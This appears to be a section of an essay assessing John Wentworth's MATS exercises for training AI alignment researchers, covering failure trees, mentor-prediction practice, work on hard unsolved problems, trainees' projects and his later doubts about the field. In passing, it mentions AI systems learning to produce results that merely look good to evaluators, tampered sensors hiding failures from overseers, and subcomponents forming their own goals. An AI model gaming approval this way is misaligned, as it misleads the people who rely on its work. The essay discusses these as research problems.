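
Participants could test a strategy with the existing-evidence exercise, which involved finding its closest real-world analogy. Rohan recorded the comparison between AI debate and jury trials. A jury also hears two opposing sides on a matter it has no special knowledge of, and juries are far from perfect at finding the truth. Wentworth took this as a pretty bad sign for debate. Rohan was inclined to agree, but wanted to hear the best case for debate first.

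The analogy supports the first failure in the branch, but not very strongly. Juries make some of their mistakes because nobody saw the crime, and better arguments can't supply a missing witness. Lawyers also differ in skill, while a developer could train two equally able debaters. We would want to know whether juries reach the truth more often after hearing both sides than they would by looking at the evidence alone, which is possible even if courts are wrong fairly often.

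When the tree becomes unmanageable, participants look for failures that turn up in many branches. Wentworth called these taut constraints, meaning the ones that actually limit what anyone can do. If each cake takes three eggs and a baker has only three, more flour won't produce a second cake. Similarly, a cleverer debate format won't help much if nobody can check the translation.

Other branches of the tree also lead to ontology identification, the problem of matching an AI's concepts to ours. If people train an AI by rewarding results that look good to them, it may learn to produce results that merely look good. One possible fix is to find the AI's own representation of the real result, which requires the same matching. If one AI interprets another, someone has to check that the interpreter's labels mean what people think they mean. Wentworth expected anyone who went deep enough into the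 tree to keep running into this problem.

Wentworth's evidence, in *MATS Models*, was that he, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant had all arrived at essentially this problem by very different routes. Christiano had spent years on approaches that Wentworth considered dead ends, then got there within months of adopting a similar method, in which a "builder" proposes a strategy and a "breaker" looks for a case where it fails. This is suggestive, but Wentworth picked three people who agreed, and did not count researchers who had attacked their own plans just as hard and arrived at other problems.

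A failure can also recur because the strategies in the tree are too similar. If three-quarters of the proposals are ways of using AI to align AI, they will share weaknesses. Before the winter group's second round, participants read Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect alignment to fail, or Wentworth's posts criticising popular strategies. The reading gave them better objections, but it also made their trees weaker evidence that Wentworth's favourite problem is the central one.

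The exercise was hard to organise. About fifteen people in the summer cohort wrote one tree as a giant nested list in a shared document. Wentworth found it delightfully chaotic, but many participants complained that they couldn't manage it. The winter participants worked in groups of two or three. Rohan thought that people could work quickly only if they already knew many proposals and their weaknesses, and suggested that beginners look them up as they go.

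### What unlimited computing power leaves unsolved

The hypercomputer exercise is a different way to find the hard parts of a problem. Participants imagine a USB stick that runs any program within microseconds, however many steps it takes. They then choose a task for a program to do, such as finding the goals of a bacterium from a complete physical description of it, or finding the structures in a neural network that correspond to human concepts. They may leave parts of the program blank, as long as they think about what each part's inputs and outputs should be. The program also has to keep working in situations unlike those in its training data.

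Suppose a participant wants to find a network's concept of a dog using a hypercomputer, which has unlimited speed. A program could try every possible rule for reading "dog" off the network's internal activity and keep the rules that match human labels. But if there are only 30 possible pictures and people have labelled 20 of them, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label the other ten, and all of them fit the existing labels. Extra speed doesn't help choose among them, so the participant still has to write a way of scoring the candidates that picks out the right one.

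Rohan thought this was only an "ok exercise", and couldn't think how to start writing any of the programs, so never reached an interesting barrier. A later exercise, in which participants invented measuring instruments for alignment, also produced little that Rohan found interesting. Both exercises probably work better for people who already have a few half-worked-out approaches.

### Learning to predict a mentor's objections

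In the summer round, participants also spent two days on an exercise called "train a shoulder John", and a third day training a shoulder version of Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. The name comes from the idea of a shoulder advisor, an imagined version of someone you know who comments on what you are doing. Duncan Sabien, a former instructor at the Center for Applied Rationality, wrote a primer on the technique, *Shoulder Advisors 101*. He uses his advisors to remind himself how a person typically responds, and doesn't expect them to predict that person's exact words.

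Wentworth gave participants intensive feedback during these days so that they could learn to anticipate his objections and abandon a weak plan without waiting for him to read it. One person who had tried a version of the exercise at a conference reported that it helped them see that their research ideas were really research topics, which is close to what Hubinger had said about the common first ideas. Wentworth thought these sessions took too much effort for most groups to copy. He counted them among the things that he tentatively estimated had saved the typical participant about three years.

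Several readers worried about teaching people to think this way. If experienced researchers all reject an idea for the same mistaken reason, a newcomer working alone might pursue it long enough to find the mistake, but one who hears a plausible objection on the first day probably won't. One reader thought it was easier to question a dismissal in a paper than one from a mentor in conversation. Another suspected that imaginary Yudkowskys had already done alignment research more harm than good by pushing people to think in a crude version of his concepts.

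Wentworth replied that he normally gave very little direct feedback, because he didn't want participants to get used to deferring to him. He thought people should do most of these exercises with peers whose judgement they would readily question. He had also called the exercise "shoulder John" so that people would keep their model of him separate from their own views. As evidence that this had worked, he described several conversations in which he disagreed with a participant, who answered that their model of him had predicted this.

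That is fairly good evidence that the participant didn't simply defer. As Wentworth admitted, it doesn't quite show that they were thinking in their own concepts, since two people can disagree about a plan while describing it in the same terms. The reply is also a weaker answer to the worry about shared mistakes, because peers who have all learned the same objections can still repeat a bad one to each other.

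### Practice on Hard Problems

Wentworth thought that turning out researchers with his own range of skills would take about a year, and the summer programme lasted three months. One of the two main things he said it lacked was practice on what he called Hard Problems, ones that had stumped everyone who tried them. (The other was technical study.) He had spent at least a month on each of five:

- an efficient method for 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of simple logical conditions can all be true together
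- multiplying matrices in roughly n² steps
- factoring whole numbers efficiently
- the Collatz conjecture, about what happens when you repeatedly halve even numbers, and triple odd ones and add one
- beating the financial markets

Participants had to aim to solve the problem outright. Someone who only wants to make progress can usually make some by applying the usual tools in the usual way, but someone who means to solve the problem has to ask why those tools failed everyone else and look for a better way to find the missing insight. Wentworth thought this taught people to guess the result before starting a long calculation, to get feedback from the world early, and to turn an intuition into a proof by tracing it back to its source. He expected participants to put in real effort and probably fail.

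We now know that nobody could have reached one of Wentworth's targets, which was to multiply two n-by-n matrices in about n² steps. The ordinary method takes about n³ steps, and any method needs at least about n² because the answer has n² entries. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that takes about n^2.25 steps, which outside researchers have since re-proved. In November it released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, so the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The November paper formalises the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices takes a trillion steps by the ordinary method and a billion by the best possible one. Wentworth's target was about 100 million, and the gap grows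 with the size of the matrices.

This is a reason for teachers to set the problem differently. A student told to find an n² method could only fail, but one asked how fast matrix multiplication can be might have found a better method or proved that n² is impossible. A reader of *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* had suggested that people who suspect a hard part is impossible should try to prove it, then see whether they can reframe the problem.

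The proof is not much of a reason to drop the exercise, because Wentworth wanted people to practise certain habits, and they could do that even if the target was unreachable. His list already included an efficient method for 3SAT, which most computer scientists believed to be impossible. The proof also doesn't show whether spending a month on such a problem makes anyone better at alignment. Wentworth's evidence on that was mainly his own experience.

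Matrix multiplication is now a worse exercise in one way, because a student can look up the answer. But many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, and they were wrong. A teacher who knows this can watch whether a student who hasn't heard the result ever begins to doubt that the exponent is 2.

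## What did participants go on to do, and did the training work?

In September 2022, as the first summer was ending, Wentworth estimated that the programme had saved the median participant about three of the roughly five years he thought newcomers usually needed. If each of his dozen or so participants had gained that much, the summer would have saved about 36 years in total. A reader replied that, if this was true, training was clearly a better use of Wentworth's time than his own research. Wentworth disagreed because he thought alignment research could grow only so far until somebody found a paradigm, and finding one was a technical problem.

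He called the estimate very tentative and subjective. He based it on his impression that participants were proposing projects about as good as those of a typical person three years further along. He had no comparison group, nobody rated the ideas blind, and it was too early to see whether better ideas would lead to better research. Participants had also just spent two days learning to predict his objections, so they proposed ideas he objected to less, whether or not those ideas were better. Someone like Hubinger, who disagreed with Wentworth about the common first ideas, would have been a more informative judge.

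Wentworth suggested that other programmes could measure how often people switch projects. Someone who switches has usually changed their mind about the problem. He warned that the measure would become unreliable if people aimed at it directly. It was already a doubtful measure of his own stream, because he had encouraged participants to change direction, and most did so several times.

### A participant's view of the winter training

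In *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, Rohan called the winter training a very good experience overall. Rohan most wanted to return to the exercises on explaining mathematics slightly out of reach, formally defining an intuitive concept, proving an intuitive claim, and planning how to contribute to alignment. Rohan had never thought of defining an agent's boundary mathematically, and was pleased that interesting ideas came quite easily. Rohan also planned to repeat the blank-document exercise, having spent only about an hour on it.

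Not all of this led to finished work in the six weeks. Rohan studied transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, for the writing week, but never got round to posting the explanation that participants were supposed to publish. In the conjecture workshop, which Wentworth later said he had mishandled, Rohan couldn't quickly find a suitable claim and practised on one that made little sense. Rohan enjoyed hearing Wentworth's feedback on everyone's plans, but thought most of its value came from Wentworth's incidental remarks, and that people could get the same from reading his posts.

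The experiments that Rohan and some of the others couldn't do were about a network's loss curvature. The loss is the network's error on its training data, and the curvature describes how fast that error rises when the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, change slightly. The full table of curvatures, called the Hessian, has a row and a column for every weight. Even a small digit recogniser with one layer of 100 units has 79,510 weights, so its Hessian has about 6.3 billion entries. A laptop will probably run out of memory computing the whole table, and avoiding that takes some practical linear algebra.

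Wentworth agreed that many of the exercises had needed more time. For the parts people had found hard, he recommended his lectures on applied linear algebra, which he had not recorded in time for this group. He also thought that people have to try all the exercises, because they can't tell from a description which ones will help them. Rohan came away preferring theory and writing to experiments "at this stage". Noticing that preference is reasonable, but a week of experiments that several people couldn't finish is little basis for choosing a research style.

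### Finding a person's goals inside an AI

Jeremy Gillen, Thomas Larsen and another participant, James, wrote *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) under Wentworth in the first summer. They assumed that the first artificial general intelligence would resemble EfficientZero, a game-playing program that learns a model of its world and then searches for good actions. They proposed to train the model first, find a particular person, the operator, in it, work out what that person wants, and only then attach the part that acts.

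Their method for working out what the operator wants prefers simple goals, and goals that the operator seems to be good at achieving. For each possible goal U, let p be the chance that a randomly chosen way of behaving would achieve U at least as well as the operator's behaviour does. With the two preferences weighted equally, the goal's score is

2^(−K(U)) / p,

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U.

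Suppose a man makes tea and drops the spoon. If "he wants tea" takes 10 bits to specify, and one random behaviour in 2¹⁰ would get him tea just as well, that goal scores 2⁻¹⁰ × 2¹⁰ = 1. If "he wants tea and a spoon on the floor" takes 30 bits, and one random behaviour in 2²⁰ would achieve it just as well, it scores 2⁻³⁰ × 2²⁰, or about a thousandth. The first goal scores higher, so under this method the dropped spoon is put down to clumsiness. The two goals would have tied if only one behaviour in 2³⁰ had achieved the second just as well. The authors expected to have to test the method on simpler agents to find the right balance between simplicity and skill.

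They got a version working with very short lists of possible goals, behaviours and environments. Applying it to a neural network is much harder, because nobody knew even in principle how to find all the programs running inside a learned model of the world. They suggested natural abstractions as one solution to this problem, called ontology identification, which Wentworth had expected people to keep running into. They also worried that the method would pick out a chess program or a thermometer, which might look more "intelligent" than any human and have a simpler goal.

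Each author ended by describing what had changed their mind. Gillen had thought the possibility of parts of the AI developing their own goals was a side issue, but now thought it was the main problem with the approach. Larsen had come to doubt that systems like EfficientZero would lead to general intelligence. James wanted more experiments, especially ones whose results would carry over to neural networks. These changes are better evidence of learning than a count of switched projects, because the authors give reasons a reader can check.

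### Counting the flat directions of a network

Gillen, Larsen and others had earlier spent eight days of Wentworth's research sprint on *Broad Basins and Data Compression* (2022). They wanted to sharpen an argument about why training tends to find compact solutions. If a network can store its training data using only some of its weights, the others can vary without increasing the error. In a landscape where height represents error and each weight is a direction, a network that compresses its data should sit in a broad, flat basin.

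For example, suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and its error is (a + b − 1)². The error is zero whenever a and b add up to 1, and you can raise a and lower b by the same amount without changing it, so one of the two directions is flat. In a larger network, the number of flat directions is roughly the number of Hessian eigenvalues close to zero. These eigenvalues are the error's curvatures along a special set of perpendicular directions.

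The team trained small networks on XOR, a task with only four data points, in which the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. They trained each size of network 150 times from random starting points. They expected most runs to end up with the largest possible number of flat directions, because solutions with fewer seemed as hard to hit by chance as a thin line on a sheet of paper. But the most common number was a little below the maximum, and wider networks reached the maximum less often. One explanation they suggested was that there might be more of the slightly less flat basins.

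They also looked for a more general measure of compression. Suppose a network has ten weights that are each on or off, which makes 1,024 possible networks, and training is equally likely to end at any of eight of them. Naming one network takes 10 bits, but 3 of those only distinguish among the eight, so the data has fixed 7. The team conjectured that this calculation, known as a KL divergence, extends the idea of counting flat directions to cases where the count doesn't work well. They admitted that the argument was somewhat empty, because the number of bits needed to describe a network depends on which networks one expected beforehand.

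The team thought that probably none of this was new to people who had studied the area. Counting flat directions also turned out to be a poor measure. A comment under *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* explains why with a network that has a single weight w. If the error is w⁴ or w⁶, the curvature at zero is zero in both cases, so the Hessian doesn't distinguish them. But if you tolerate an error of one in a million, w can stray about 0.03 from zero in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The team had asked a good question, but singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that existed well before the sprint, already had a better measure, which captures this difference. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, presents the theory as a way to understand and predict how AI systems learn and generalise.

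### Careers and later use of the exercises

Larsen's career is the best documented. According to MATS's 2026 page *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, he worked with Wentworth in summer 2022 and then with Nate Soares in the next cohort. He continued that work at MIRI, then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation. He is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and also helps choose grants at the Long-Term Future Fund.

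Larsen says there that MATS helped him learn about alignment more than three times as fast. Otherwise, he would have been studying a mathematical theory called infra-Bayesianism on his own, because he liked mathematics and had no view about which parts of alignment mattered. This supports Wentworth's belief that he could help people choose better problems. But Larsen is describing MATS as a whole, including his time with Soares, on a page meant to attract applicants. The speedup is also much smaller than Wentworth's estimate implies. Someone who learns three times as fast for three months saves six months, and would have to learn thirteen times as fast to save three years.

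MATS reports that more than 527 researchers have trained with it since late 2021 and that 80% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Those figures cover every stream of a highly selective programme, so they are very weak evidence about the effect of Wentworth's exercises. Larsen also moved into policy and forecasting, away from the theory of agency, the subject Wentworth most wanted to train people in.

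There are a few signs that other people have used the exercises. Someone tried the famous-papers exercise in a separate course on explaining alignment research, but got little from it beyond obvious advice, such as putting one idea in each paragraph. The 2026 essay that took up Wentworth's advice to start with evidence that is easy to get shows that he has had some influence on how people work, though its author learned the habit from his write-up and doesn't describe running the workshops.

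### Why Wentworth changed his mind

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, published in December 2024, Wentworth wrote that his hope that alignment would soon stop being preparadigmatic was "basically dead". He now thought that most researchers were streetlighting, which means working on problems because they are easy. The term comes from a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

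He had two explanations, and the first doesn't require anyone to make a mistake. One newcomer, Alice, works on a hard problem for a few months, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Another, Bob, works on an easy problem and gets some results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Suppose half of newcomers start on hard problems and half on easy ones, and that each year 20% of those on hard problems continue, compared with 80% of those on easy ones. After two years, 4% of the first group and 64% of the second remain, so about 94% of those left are working on easy problems.

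Wentworth acknowledged that this would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. The model explains how a field could come to neglect hard problems, but it doesn't show that the alignment field has done so. He took it as given that it had, and referred readers to earlier posts for the arguments.

His second explanation is psychological. In his example, Carol is trying to get an AI to reveal what it knows. She realises that if someone has tampered with the AI's sensors, she may never find out that anything is wrong, so she can't learn from her mistakes. She briefly wonders how to do without reliable sensors, but sees nowhere to start, flinches, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies this, for example by saying that the full problem is impossible or that future AIs will solve it.

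Wentworth pointed to a workshop where people had to solve puzzle-game levels on the first attempt and apparently kept introducing assumptions that made the problem easier. One reader doubted that researchers flinch from difficulty like this, since others reward them for pointing out new difficulties. Another said people had openly admitted it five years earlier. Some researchers probably do flinch, but the theory is hard to test. Researchers who flinch and researchers with a good reason to start with an easier problem will both give a reason, and Wentworth's account gives no clear way to tell them apart.

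Wentworth thought the solution was to find people who can see a way to make progress on the hard problems, because they have less reason to avoid them. In his experience, these were most notably physicists, and they needed to be at roughly the level of a physics postdoc. The alternative was to train people, and he had "tried that to some extent", but he now thought there was no substitute for years of technical study. He didn't say which of his trainees had fallen short, or how. His example of people who could make progress was the crowd at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, but people who choose to attend are already unusually interested in the hard problems and likely to have ideas about them.

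In the discussion that followed, Wentworth explained that he had chosen physics postdocs mostly because they know a lot of applied mathematics. People usually find a way into a hard problem by noticing that it resembles another one and borrowing the tools that work there. Wentworth himself has only an undergraduate degree, and he thought people could in principle learn most of this mathematics through self-study if they stayed motivated, so he had not concluded that only physicists can do the work. He still recommended practising on unsolved problems, preferably outside AI.

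Wentworth's reversal is smaller than it first appears. He had always said that his summer programme lacked enough technical study, but he used to think that a full training would take about a year. His 2022 estimate could even be right, since it was about the quality of people's project ideas, and someone can learn to recognise a bad plan in a summer but still lack the mathematics to carry out a good one. He did give up the hope, part of his 2021 case for training over selection, that a teacher could turn capable people into the researchers he needed within months.

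### Was he right about the field?

Wentworth blamed recruitment for the shortage. He thought most newcomers came through student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good, and that they were mostly ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. A commenter familiar with MATS's admissions replied that only about 20% of scholars in its last four or so programmes had been undergraduates. The commenter added that half of those accepted tended to be working professionals, and that student groups ranked only sixth among the main sources of recent applicants.

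Wentworth was wrong about where people in MATS came from, but he could still be right about what they know, since a working professional may know much less mathematics than a physics postdoc. In *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, MATS put the share of postdocs, across all subjects, at about 10% and said it would like more.

When LessWrong users later reviewed the best posts of 2024, one gave Wentworth's post a score of −4, partly because of this mistake about MATS scholars. The reviewer also thought that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was sensible prioritisation. A 30% chance of solving a problem worth 10 has three times the expected value of a 1% chance of solving one worth 100. Wentworth would reply that much of the easier work is worth close to nothing, because it won't matter once we have solved the rest of the problem. They disagree about particular research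 projects, and the arithmetic and the joke about the keys can't settle that.

Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, argued that most work in any field is poor and that a few people make progress anyway. Wentworth accepted this but said that in alignment the poor work was also the most popular. Gao answered that the same had been true of AI itself, where many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and hardly anyone noticed the paper showing how predictably such models improve with scale. The two agreed about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, which Wentworth said would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if we had about ten times as much time as we seem to have. This is a considerable exception to his claim about the field, since interpretability is one of its larger branches.

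Others disagreed about which skills are missing. Aysja, a LessWrong writer, thought the hard parts of alignment need people who can invent concepts, notice their own confusion and stay confused for years, as Einstein did for about a decade. Wentworth's exercises were aimed more at skills like these than at what a physics degree teaches, but a three-month programme can hardly give anyone practice at staying confused for years. It may even discourage it. One commenter complained that MATS participants soon have to think about grant applications and which organisation to join, which pushes them towards work that shows quick results. The commenter familiar with MATS agreed that some scholars should have a year or two of funding to explore.

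A more favourable reviewer found the post's account of flinching insightful, but gave the post +4 rather than +9 because Wentworth seemed to assume that people must confront the whole problem directly. The reviewer thought that people with good enough research taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity. If so, Wentworth's exercises on finding the most important problem are less necessary than he believed. But newcomers would still have to develop that taste, and the reviewer didn't say how.
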